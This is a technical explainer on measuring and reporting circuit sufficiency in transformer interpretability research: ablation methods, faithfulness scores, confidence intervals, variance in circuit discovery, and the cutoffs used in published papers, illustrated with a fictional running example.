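# How to report circuit sufficiency from ablation curves: cutoffs, fitted curves, confidence bounds and no-effect levels

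## Circuits, ablation curves and what a sufficiency claim says

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. In this field, a circuit is a subset of a network's components or connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. The circuit is sufficient if it performs the task nearly as well as the full network when everything outside it is disabled. To test this, researchers ablate the outside components, replacing their activity with an uninformative value, and measure how much performance remains. Repeating the test at many circuit sizes gives an ablation curve, a plot of task performance against the number of components kept. Papers usually reduce the curve to one number, the size of the smallest tested circuit whose performance passes a chosen cutoff. That number depends on the cutoff, the sizes tested and chance. Toxicologists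 face much the same problem when they estimate a harmless dose from a dose-response curve.

### Heads, edges and circuits

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a list of numbers, at each token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Some layers are MLPs, small conventional networks that work on one position at a time. The others are attention layers, each made up of several attention heads that run in parallel and move information from one position to another. Much circuit research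 uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 attention layers of 12 heads each, 144 in all.

Since these parts interact only by adding to a shared stream, a researcher can draw the model as a graph whose nodes are the heads and MLP layers. An edge from one node to a later one represents the share of the later node's input that the earlier node contributed. There are far more edges than nodes. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) uses a graph of GPT-2 small with 156 nodes and 32,491 edges.

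Reports of circuit size need to specify the unit. The best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, described by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) in *Interpretability in the Wild*, has 26 heads. That is 18% of the model's heads, but the paper reports 1.1% because it counts each head separately at each token position.

Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, define it more modestly as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. This second definition already includes sufficiency, and whoever applies it has to decide what fraction counts as substantial.

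### Switching off the rest

A circuit cannot run by itself because its nodes still need inputs from nodes outside it, so the researcher has to supply replacement values, as Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Zero ablation uses zeros, which is simple but crude, since later components may depend on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant. Mean ablation uses that average. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which preserves what such sentences have in common and removes the information about which name occurs twice. Resample ablation uses the component's value on another prompt. The choice of method can change the score a good deal, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

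In the usual sufficiency test, the researcher runs the model on a normal prompt, ablates every component outside the circuit and checks whether the model still gives the right answer. In the reverse procedure, the researcher runs the model on an altered prompt that lacks the relevant information, pastes in the circuit's activations from the normal prompt and checks whether this restores the right answer. Miller and colleagues note that after pasting, the signal can still travel through edges outside the circuit, while ablating those edges forces it through the circuit alone. Ablation is therefore the stricter test of a circuit in isolation, and it is the one that produces an ablation curve.

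An ablation curve is evidence only about sufficiency. Necessity and minimality are separate claims. A circuit is necessary if ablating it, with the rest of the model intact, destroys the behaviour, and minimal if it has no parts to spare. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical sub-circuits in parallel, either of which can produce the answer, so each is sufficient but neither is necessary. Removing parts one at a time isn't enough to establish minimality. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a toy circuit of three parts that fails when any single part is removed but still works when two particular parts are removed together.

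### The IOI task and how to score it

The standard example task is indirect object identification, or IOI. The model reads an unfinished sentence such as "After Anna and Paul sat down, Paul passed the salt to" and should continue with "Anna", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and traced how GPT-2 small handles them. In their account, some attention heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name, and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

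Two common scores use logits, the raw scores a language model gives each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct name has a higher logit than the other name, so random guessing would give about 0.50. The logit difference is the correct name's logit minus the other name's, averaged over prompts. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small had an accuracy of 99.3% and a mean logit difference of 3.56.

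Accuracy and logit difference can give different results. Accuracy ignores the margin, so a circuit may lose much of its logit difference without changing any answers. The logit difference is an average over prompts, so a minority of them can largely determine it. Miller and colleagues found that the 26-head circuit matches the full model's logit difference on average but is too high or too low on many individual prompts.

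To compare circuits across tasks, researchers rescale the score into normalised faithfulness:

F = (circuit − fully ablated) / (full − fully ablated)

Each term is the same score, measured on the circuit, the fully ablated model or the intact model. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses this formula with the logit difference as the score. A value of 0 means that the circuit scores the same as the fully ablated model, and 1 means that it scores the same as the intact model.

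Subtracting the ablated baseline matters a lot when the metric is accuracy. Suppose the full model scores 0.96, the ablated model scores 0.50 by guessing, and a circuit scores 0.73. The circuit's score is 76% of the full model's, but F is 0.50 because the circuit recovers only half of the model's improvement over guessing. Some published percentages omit the subtraction. Wang and colleagues report that their circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance because its logit difference is 0.46 below the model's 3.56, and their formula has no ablated baseline.

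F can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, report F = 1.486 under mean ablation for automatically discovered IOI circuits of about 260 edges. GPT-2 small contains heads that lower the correct name's logit, so a circuit that leaves out their influence can produce a larger margin than the full model.

A score near 1 also doesn't show that the circuit gives the same answers as the model. Zhang and colleagues measured F = 0.956 for the 26-head circuit, which agreed with the model 99.5% of the time on prompts that the model got right but 15.2% of the time on prompts that it got wrong. The model makes so few errors on IOI that they barely affect the average. Sufficiency is therefore a claim about doing the task, and showing that the circuit explains the model's mistakes requires a different test.

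### Making the curve

The procedure has five steps.

1. Rank the components by importance. The direct way is to ablate each one alone and record the loss. With tens of thousands of edges this is expensive, and most methods estimate the loss from gradients instead.
2. Pick a size k and keep the k top-ranked components.
3. Ablate all the others.
4. Run the result on a set of test prompts and score it.
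5. Repeat for a grid of sizes, from k = 0 (everything ablated) up to the full model.

Elimadi did this for IOI with edges as the components and 200 test prompts, on a copy of GPT-2 small with some further ordinary training. F first reached 0.85 at 1,000 edges, 0.90 at 4,000 and 0.95 at 16,000, about half the graph. These sizes are points on a grid, so F actually crosses each level between the size given and the next smaller one. Mueller and colleagues use a grid of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the components to all of them.

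A curve depends on how the components are ranked, and rankings are mostly based on scoring components one at a time, which can mislead when components depend on one another. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a small example, a transformer with 16 heads that sorts the debris of particle collisions into two classes. The researchers chose six heads and added them in order of their individual scores, with all other heads set to zero. They measured AUC, a classification score on which guessing earns 0.5. The top head alone reached 88.6% of the full model's AUC. The fifth head had one of the worst individual scores of the six, yet adding it raised the AUC from 0.909 to 0.947, more than any of the three additions before it. The researchers attribute this to the head being useful only when the heads that feed it are already present. Real curves may therefore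 have jumps, including late ones.

The same experiment included 200 random sets of six heads as a control, and eight of them did at least as well as the chosen set. A point on an ablation curve shows that one particular set of k components suffices. Other sets of the same size may also suffice, and a better search might find a smaller one. Similarly, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that in language models, repeated runs of a circuit-finding algorithm on the same task returned different edges that did the same job.

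### A running example

The data below are fictional, so that every reporting rule can be applied to the same known numbers. A researcher studies a model with 144 heads on a two-choice task like IOI. The researcher has already ranked the heads and tests circuits of ten sizes on the same 200 prompts. A larger version of the experiment has 800 prompts and the same proportion correct at each circuit size.

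| Heads kept (k) | Correct of 200 | Accuracy | F | Correct of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.500 | 0.00 | 400 |
| 5 | 112 | 0.560 | 0.13 | 448 |
| 10 | 138 | 0.690 | 0.41 | 552 |
| 15 | 160 | 0.800 | 0.65 | 640 |
| 20 | 174 | 0.870 | 0.80 | 696 |
| 30 | 171 | 0.855 | 0.77 | 684 |
| 40 | 178 | 0.890 | 0.85 | 712 |
| 60 | 186 | 0.930 | 0.93 | 744 |
| 90 | 190 | 0.950 | 0.98 | 760 |
| 144 | 192 | 0.960 | 1.00 | 768 |

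At k = 40, for instance, accuracy is 178/200 = 0.890, and F is (0.890 − 0.500) / (0.960 − 0.500) = 0.85.

Readers of the resulting paper will want to know how many heads the task needs, but the table has no obvious answer. Accuracy climbs steeply up to about 20 heads and then rises slowly over the remaining 124, with no clear point where the circuit is complete. Three fewer prompts are also answered correctly at k = 30 than at k = 20. This drop may be due to chance in the choice of prompts, or it may be real, if some of the ten added heads work against the correct answer, as a few heads in GPT-2 small do.

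How much luck to expect is something one can calculate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating test questions as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. The quantity of interest is the accuracy over that whole population, and the measured accuracy p is an estimate of it. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. For n independent prompts, each marked right or wrong, it is

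SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At k = 40 the standard error is √(0.89 × 0.11 / 200) = 0.022. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 0.847 to 0.933. If the researcher repeated the experiment many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of the intervals made this way would contain the true accuracy.

That interval is wide for this purpose, since it includes the measured accuracies at k = 20, 30 and 60 as well as the one at 40. Converted to faithfulness, it runs from about 0.75 to 0.94. Even this range is too narrow, because the conversion treats the full model's accuracy of 0.960 as exact, although it was also estimated from 200 prompts.

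Increasing the number of prompts fourfold, from 200 to 800, halves the standard error at k = 40 to 0.011. This also halves the width of the interval, which now runs from 0.868 to 0.912. Since the proportions are identical in the two versions, any rule that gives a different size for 800 prompts than for 200 does so only because the amount of data changed.

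## Measuring the curve and its noise

The interval from 0.847 to 0.933 at 40 heads accounts only for the random draw of the 200 prompts, with the scoring rule, ablation method and ranking of heads held fixed. Other reasonable choices of these three can move the curve more than the draw of prompts does, so a researcher should settle them before calculating any statistics and report them with the result.

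### The ablation rule

The F of 0.956 that Zhang and colleagues measured for the 26-head IOI circuit came from mean ablation. With the same heads and test prompts, F was 0.644 under resample ablation, which took replacement values from a sentence of the same form containing three different names. With a cutoff of 0.85, the circuit passes under mean ablation but fails under resample ablation. Zhang and colleagues also measured an F of 0.906 under optimal ablation, which replaces each component's output with a constant trained to keep the circuit's output close to the full model's.

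No correction factor converts scores under one ablation rule into scores under another. On a task that involves completing a Python function's documentation, a circuit of 129 edges scored 0.729 under mean ablation and 0.918 under resampling, the reverse of the IOI result. The rules disturb the model in different ways. A resampled value carries details from another sentence, which can cause errors in the remaining components. Averaging cancels most of those details but may give a value that the model never produces on a real sentence.

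The problem has been known since 2024, when Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then rescored the IOI circuit while varying the procedure. The score rose substantially when they ablated edges instead of whole nodes, and fell when they ablated at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies. It also rose steadily with the number of sentences in the average, and the original study had used about seven per template. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's, but calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher figure.

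Some of these disagreements arise because the rules test different tasks. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The circuit can omit this edge under resampling, which preserves the information, but must include it under zero ablation, which removes the information. Similarly, an IOI circuit tested with zero ablation has to compute that the next word should be a name, whereas mean ablation already supplies that information.

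These choices can change the size of the reported circuit a thousandfold. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran IOI on GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published code. A threshold rule then looked for an acceptable circuit among ten sizes, from 10 to 10,000 edges. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced one, 2,492 gave the smallest size and 2,067 the largest. The pairing of ablation method with the altered prompts that supply replacement values explained 78.8% of the variance in the logarithm of size, while the threshold explained 4.1%. These shares come from one model and one task, and about half of the 7,561 combinations used a metric that scores the damage from removing the circuit, which does not test sufficiency. Still, a paper's ablation rule probably needs more justification than its cutoff.

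### Units, scores and sizes

Ablation should remove the kind of unit the claim is about, so if a circuit consists of edges, the test should cut edges. Ablating whole nodes lets each surviving node use connections that the circuit leaves out. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that this can make the circuit look better than it is.

The code also has to ablate the intended unit. In GPT-2, an attention layer places its heads' outputs side by side and multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. Code that zeroes a head-sized slice after this multiplication removes a mixture of all the heads' outputs. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and compared it with the correct version, which zeroes the slice before the mixing. On a task of copying repeated words, the two versions' estimates of head importance had a correlation of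 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. A short automated test can catch the error by checking that the intervention changes only one head's slice.

Accuracy is the natural score for a claim about doing the task, but it loses information at the extremes. Huang's GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly and 0.0% of a set of arithmetic prompts. At zero, accuracy cannot fall further, and near 100% even large losses of margin may leave it unchanged. The log-probability of the correct answer varied usefully in both cases. In the running example, accuracy moves only from 0.930 to 0.960 between 60 and 144 heads, so it would be useful to plot logit differences as well.

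Zhang and colleagues recommend fixing the grid of sizes before the final evaluation and reporting the number of components at each size, along with the score of the empty circuit. In the running example, accuracy passes 0.85 between 15 and 20 heads. Adding sizes in that gap after seeing the results would locate the crossing more precisely, but it would also make it more likely that some size passes by chance, which biases any rule that picks the first passing size.

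### Three sets of prompts

Ranking the components, selecting a circuit and reporting its score each need a separate set of prompts. Ranking favours components that happened to help on the ranking prompts, and selection favours circuits that happened to score well on the selection prompts, so scores on either set tend to be too high.

Zhang and colleagues used 13,000 IOI prompts for discovery, 10,000 for circuit selection and a pool of 100,000 for testing. They also kept the prompts that supply replacement values separate across the three sets. Huang used 200 prompts, half to choose heads and half to test them, and fixed the split before measuring any head. The effects of all 144 heads ranked almost identically in the two halves (rank correlation 0.974).

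Disjoint sets can still be too similar. If the same 15 templates generate all three sets, the test prompts differ from the others only in their names, places and objects. A good score then supports a claim about those templates only.

### Separate curves for right and wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues suggest splitting the test prompts by whether the full model answers them correctly, and keeping that split fixed for every circuit size and ablation rule. At each size, the researcher measures how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model, separately for the two groups. This produces one agreement curve for the model's correct answers and another for its errors. If the circuit and the model give different wrong answers, that counts as disagreement.

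The 26-head IOI circuit's 15.2% agreement on errors also comes from mean ablation. Under resampling, the circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, although its F was much lower and its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%. In a two-choice task, a circuit that guessed at random would reproduce half of the errors, and one that always answered correctly would reproduce none. At 15.2%, the circuit correctly answers most of the prompts that the full model gets wrong.

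The two curves are more informative than their difference because a narrow gap can result from low agreement on correct answers. For an eight-head circuit on the Python task, the gap fell from 41.3 percentage points under mean ablation to 8.2 under resampling, mainly because agreement on correct answers dropped from 77.1% to 47.2%.

The curve for errors also needs far more data. The full model in the running example gets 8 of 200 prompts wrong, so a single one of those prompts moves the error curve by 12.5 points. Even the version with 800 prompts has only 32 errors. Zhang and colleagues ran the full model on all 100,000 test prompts and kept its 884 errors and a random 10,000 of its correct answers. They then weighted the results to restore the original proportions. This works well when running the full model takes little compute and evaluating the circuits takes much more.

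### What an error bar covers

After the researcher has fixed these choices, chance still affects the measurements at several points. Most published error bars cover only the source of variation in the first row of this table.

| What varies | How to measure its effect | Does the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | Resample the prompts | Yes, if they are independent |
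| Templates | Resample whole templates | No |
| Replacement values | Draw new source prompts | Only if each test prompt has its own |
| Discovery data | Rank the components again on new data | No |
| Seeds used in discovery | Rerun with new seeds | No |
| Numerical precision | Rerun at higher precision | No |

Even for independent prompts, the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side fails when accuracy is close to 0 or 1. If a circuit answers all 200 prompts correctly, then p = 1, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, as if 200 prompts had proved that the circuit never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval instead. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measured value. With z = 1.96, its limits are

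[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 200 correct out of 200, the Wilson interval is 0.981 to 1. For the full model in the running example, with 192 correct, it is 0.923 to 0.980, while the usual formula gives 0.933 to 0.987. The Wilson interval extends further down because a few errors in 200 are compatible with a noticeably higher error rate. Ablation curves end near the full model's accuracy, which is often above 95% on popular test tasks, so the problem with the usual formula arises in the range where researchers look for sufficiency.

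Normalised faithfulness has no such simple formula, since it is a ratio of three estimates. The standard solution is the bootstrap. The researcher draws 200 prompts from the original 200 with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, recalculates F, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of the results estimates the sampling error. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested circuits containing 5% of a model's edges, in 49 combinations of model and prompt type with 200 test prompts each. They repeatedly drew two bootstrap samples from each test set and recorded the 95th percentile of the difference in F between them. Across the combinations, this percentile had a median of 5.6 percentage points and ranged from 1.3 to 21.9. If the errors are roughly normal, the median corresponds to a 95%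 interval of about 4 points on each side of F.

They had to discard one more case, in which the difference was about 122 points. In that case the fully ablated model scored almost as well as the intact one, so the denominator of F was close to zero. It is worth checking that this denominator is several times its standard error before quoting F.

### Prompts that share a template

The binomial formula assumes that prompts are independent, but prompts built from one template are not independent if the circuit handles some sentence forms better than others. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit scores consistently higher when the repeated name comes first in the sentence than when it comes second. Rai and colleagues report an automatically discovered circuit in GPT-2 small with F = 0.76 on sentences that begin with the repeated name and 0.40 on the others.

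The clustered standard error allows for this. For each template, add up the deviations of its prompts from the overall accuracy. A prompt contributes 1 − p if the circuit is right and −p if it is wrong. Call the total for template g R_g. Then

SE(clustered) = √(Σ R_g²) / n

If the circuit does equally well on all templates, positive and negative deviations cancel within each template and the error is close to the binomial value. If it does well on some templates and badly on others, the deviations within each template add up to larger totals, which increases the error.

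For templates of equal size, the binomial standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same template. Suppose the 200 prompts in the running example came from 10 templates with 20 prompts each, and ρ is only 0.05. The standard error at k = 40 rises from 0.022 to 0.031. With 800 prompts from the same 10 templates, it is 0.025, compared with 0.011 from the binomial formula. Adding more prompts from these templates would never bring it below 0.022, so reducing it further would require more templates.

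Whether to cluster errors by template depends on the claim. A researcher who claims sufficiency for exactly these 10 sentence types has tested the whole population of templates and can report an accuracy for each. The clustered error is for claims about a wider task from which the templates are sampled. It is unreliable with only a few templates, and IOI studies typically have about 15.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, see a deeper problem, which they call rephrasing variance. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from the same task and compared the circuits' edges. On subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose a singular or plural verb, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups by template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. The same dependence on templates appeared on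 IOI and in a second model, Pythia-160M. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because circuits with different edges can do the same job, and one larger circuit may handle many templates. Still, the dependence on templates is a reason to plot a curve for each template before pooling them, because an average curve can pass a cutoff while one template stays near chance.

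### Points that share prompts

Researchers normally test every circuit size on the same prompts, so the errors at different sizes are correlated. An unusually hard set of prompts lowers the whole curve and an easy set raises it, so even a smooth curve can be wrong along its entire length.

For two sizes j and k, the covariance of the measured accuracies is

Cov(p_j, p_k) = (p_jk − p_j p_k) / n

where p_jk is the proportion of prompts that both circuits answer correctly. At 20 and 30 heads the circuits in the running example answer 174 and 171 prompts correctly. If the 171 are all among the 174, the errors at the two sizes have a correlation of 0.94. If the circuits share only about 149 correct answers, which is what independence would produce, the correlation is zero. The table of totals is consistent with either. A researcher therefore needs to save the result for every prompt at every size,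 in a grid with one row per prompt.

The bootstrap preserves the correlation between sizes because each draw resamples whole rows of this grid and recalculates the entire curve, including the empty-circuit and full-model scores used in F. Resampling each size separately would destroy the correlation. Fitting a curve by a method that assumes independent points would ignore it, which usually makes the fitted curve's height look more certain than it is. The correlation also makes paired differences between two sizes more precise than the separate intervals suggest.

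The shaded band in many plots consists of separate 95% intervals, one for each size, so it doesn't contain the whole true curve with 95% confidence. With ten sizes, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is higher than 5%, but lower than the 40% it would be if the intervals were independent.

### Variation from prompt to prompt

Scores can vary widely between prompts. Miller and colleagues found IOI prompts on which the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's logit difference, and the scores of the middle half of prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points.

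Wu and colleagues argue that this sample-wise variance is "largely benign". They measure unfaithfulness, |1 − F|, for each prompt separately. On one subject-verb prompt it was 0.267 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 in a larger circuit. Such extreme values persist when each prompt gets its own circuit, so averaging over prompts isn't the main cause. They occur mostly where the full model barely distinguishes between the normal and altered prompts, which makes the denominator of F tiny. The unscaled gap between circuit and model tends to be larger on prompts where the full model distinguishes the two clearly.

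They also explain why circuits of a fixed size do relatively worse on weak-signal prompts. When the signal is strong, the extra contribution comes mainly from the highest-ranked edges, which are in the circuit, so the many low-ranked edges outside it make up a larger share of the total when the signal is weak.

This explains the extreme ratios well, but not the wrong answers, which involve no division. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the IOI circuit misses the model's errors only because the model is nearly undecided on those prompts. They paired each error with a correct answer on which the model had almost the same margin. Under mean ablation, the circuit still agreed with 94.9% of the paired correct answers but only 14.8% of the errors. Even extreme ratios that are harmless individually can distort an average, since a single value of 80 among 200 prompts adds 0.4 to the mean. Dividing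 one average by another, as the usual definition of F does, avoids this.

### Replacement values, seeds and rounding

In resample ablation, the choice of source prompts, which supply the replacement values, adds random variation to the scores. If each test prompt gets its own randomly drawn source prompt, the ordinary standard error includes this variation because it is part of the spread between prompts. If all test prompts share one source or one average, any peculiarity in it shifts every score in the same direction. Adding test prompts can't reduce that error, so the researcher has to repeat the evaluation with new sources or use a large set for the average. Zhang and colleagues used 128 separate prompts for their IOI averages.

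A report should state what each seed changed, because "five seeds" can mean different things. In Mahale's experiment, the seed determined which prompts the program sampled. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for circuit research, uses three seeds to draw three sets of data and reports how much the resulting circuits overlap. In other experiments, the seed controls the search for the circuit. Zhang and colleagues ran Edge Pruning, a method that learns which edges to keep by gradual training, with three seeds on the same data and got circuits of 256, 268 and 268 edges.

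Some methods reduce the effect of seeds by design. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats discovery on many randomly reduced versions of the data and keeps a component only if it appears often enough. Across 40 seeds on 100 image classes, the circuits remained highly similar even for the least stable classes. Part of this stability comes from leaving out borderline components, so the researcher can't freely choose the circuit's size.

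Rounding is usually the smallest problem. Huang reran three experiments and reproduced all the saved results exactly. But rounding can ruin particular scores. Wu and colleagues tried KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the model's, and got infinite values on Pythia-160M because the computer had rounded some tiny probabilities to zero. Low precision can also create ties between answers. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so slightly different logits for two names may round to the same value. Accuracy then depends on how the program breaks ties, so the paper should state the rule.

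### One circuit's score and the choice of circuit

All of the intervals so far describe one fixed circuit, or one fixed ranking of components. They indicate how its score might change on new prompts, but they don't cover how the circuit itself might change if the researcher repeated the discovery. The two kinds of variation can be very different.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this by running circuit discovery from the beginning on each of 100 bootstrap-resampled datasets, for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They used EAP-IG, a discovery method that estimates each edge's importance from gradients. The Jaccard index between circuits, which is the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one, averaged 0.561 over all models and tasks. Two circuits of equal size with this index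 share about 72% of their edges.

The index varied widely around the average. On IOI it was 0.67 for GPT-2 small and 0.39 for Llama-3.2-1B. GPT-2 small reached 1.00 on subject-verb agreement, but the default settings return a single edge for that task, so the circuits had little room to differ. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, based on at least 100 resamples. For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.8 means they share 89% of their edges.

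Méloux and colleagues found more stable circuits with new datasets from the same generator (mean index 0.790) and with paraphrased prompts (0.799) than with bootstrapping. They infer that the mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than to sampling noise. However, the circuits' rate of disagreement with the full model also differed greatly between these experiments. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, it was 0.66 with bootstrapping and 0.15 with new datasets. The experiments may differ in more than how they resample, so the comparison is weak evidence about wording.

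The choice of circuit was also unstable in other designs. Rai and colleagues split the discovery data into halves and got an index of 0.580 between the resulting circuits, against 0.026 for random sets of edges of the same size. Wu and colleagues call this resampling variance and show that some of it comes from the discovery method. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and ran both EAP-IG and their own method, CEAP, on each set. Both methods change the input from the altered prompt to the normal one in small steps and add up gradients along the way. EAP-IG weights every step equally, while CEAP weights each step by how much the edge's activation changes in it. CEAP's circuits overlapped across the four sets at least as much as EAP-IG's, at similar faithfulness.

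A circuit's score can stay stable while the circuit itself changes. Méloux and colleagues also varied the settings of the discovery method on a task in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct must name a year later than the one given. Six of the seven settings produced circuits that disagreed with the model on 19% or 20% of prompts. Those circuits had between 10 and 28 edges, and one had an index of only 0.086 with the most typical circuit of the set.

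Low overlap doesn't refute a sufficiency claim. If a paper claims that 40 named heads suffice, only the score of those heads matters, and the right interval is one for the fixed circuit, like Zhang and colleagues' intervals. If the paper claims that the task needs about 40 heads, or that its method reliably finds a sufficient circuit of that size, the interval has to include the variation between discovery runs. A paper that claims its particular heads are the mechanism has to report the overlap as well. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges can be interchangeable, but Mahale's circuits were not. Pairs of them agreed on which prompts they got right barely more often than expected by chance, even at sizes where they were about 95% accurate. Mahale's pairs differed in ablation method and other settings as well as in data, which may explain the contrast.

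Running discovery many times and keeping the circuit with the best faithfulness score is a poor remedy. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports 30 discovery runs per task, with 100 prompts each, and compares circuits of the same size from the same method. Among EAP-IG circuits evaluated by resampling, the worse of two circuits had the better faithfulness score 24.4% of the time, where "worse" means less agreement with the full model's answers on held-out prompts. Under mean ablation the rate was 46.2%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The held-out comparison used resampling, which puts mean ablation at a disadvantage, but even the 24.4% error rate under resampling is high.

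A better use of repeated runs is to separate the variation due to test prompts from the variation due to discovery. Suppose the researcher in the running example repeats the ranking on 20 new datasets, builds a 40-head circuit each time, and scores each circuit on 200 fresh prompts. The variance of the 20 accuracies is approximately the sum of the variances from the two sources. If the accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.035 and the standard error from prompts is 0.022, discovery contributes a standard deviation of √(0.035² − 0.022²) ≈ 0.027. Using 800 prompts per circuit would halve the 0.022 but leave the 0.027 unchanged.

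## Reading a circuit size off a fixed cutoff

Papers usually report a single number, the first passing size. This is the smallest tested size at which the circuit's measured performance reaches the cutoff. Researchers rarely use error bars to determine it, so a circuit that clears the cutoff by one prompt counts as sufficient, just like one that clears it by twenty.

### Cutoffs in published work

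Researchers have not settled on a common cutoff, or even on what to compare the circuit with. One option is a fixed level of performance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with mostly zero weights so that their circuits would be small enough to understand. For each of 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations of some Python code, they searched for the smallest circuit with a cross-entropy loss of 0.15. At that loss, the circuit gives the right continuation a probability of about 86% (the geometric mean over prompts).

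Gao and colleagues give no reason for choosing a target loss of 0.15. A fixed target also doesn't account for the full model's performance, so it allows a large drop if the model's own loss is 0.01 and almost none if it is 0.14. But they repeated the search with other target losses and found that circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a comparable ordinary model at any given loss, so this result doesn't depend on the choice of 0.15.

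A second option is to set the cutoff relative to the full model. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) accepts circuits whose accuracy is at most 0.05 below the full graph's, and repeats the comparison with a cutoff of 90% of the full graph's accuracy. Elimadi set cutoffs on F, and the IOI circuit was 16 times as large at the highest cutoff, 0.95, as at the lowest, 0.85.

*Certified Circuits* reports the circuit size at which accuracy peaks, which avoids having to choose a level. This makes sense for its image classifiers, whose accuracy rises with circuit size, peaks and then falls as distracting features enter the circuit. On ImageNet photographs, ordinary circuits in one classifier peaked at 83% accuracy with 70% of the components, while the full model scored 78%. On language tasks the curve levels off instead, so the highest point can be almost anywhere on the plateau. Ordinary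 IOI circuits in GPT-2 small peaked at 30% of the edges on prompts like those used for discovery and at 80% on a shifted set, though peak accuracy barely changed, from 1.00 to 0.99.

Other researchers judge the curve by eye. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, plotted faithfulness against the number of neurons kept in Llama 3.1 8B, on subject-verb agreement tasks with 40 held-out prompt pairs each. They conclude that about 200 neurons are enough for near-perfect results. Without a fixed cutoff, another reader could take a different number from the same plot. The ranking of methods doesn't depend on a cutoff, because the plots compare several kinds of component across a range of sizes.

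Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 medium completes syllogisms of the form "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They ablated the heads outside the circuit, restored the circuit's own heads from the early layers to the late ones, and compared the logit difference with the full model's, drawn as a dashed line. They called the circuit sufficient if the logit difference returned to the line, but did not state how close it had to come. On syllogisms with false premises it rose but did not recover, so they concluded that the circuit was insufficient there. They also judged the circuit sufficient for a type of syllogism that the full model completed correctly only 43% of the time, which is a weak result because the circuit only had to match a model that got most of those syllogisms wrong.

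| Work | Wording of the rule | Compared with | Reason for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | "The target loss is 0.15 everywhere unless otherwise specified" | A fixed loss | None given |
| Senthil Kumar, main rule | "smallest circuit whose validation accuracy is within 0.05" of the full graph's | Each method's own full graph | Fixed before the main experiments, but no reason for 0.05 |
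| Senthil Kumar, repeat | "Edges needed to recover 90% of full-model accuracy" | Each method's own full graph | A check on the main rule |
| *Certified Circuits* | "Peak cACC and corresponding circuit size" (cACC is accuracy averaged over classes) | Other sizes on the same curve | No level to choose |
| Arora and colleagues | "near-perfect faithfulness and completeness" | The full model and the ablated model | No numerical level |
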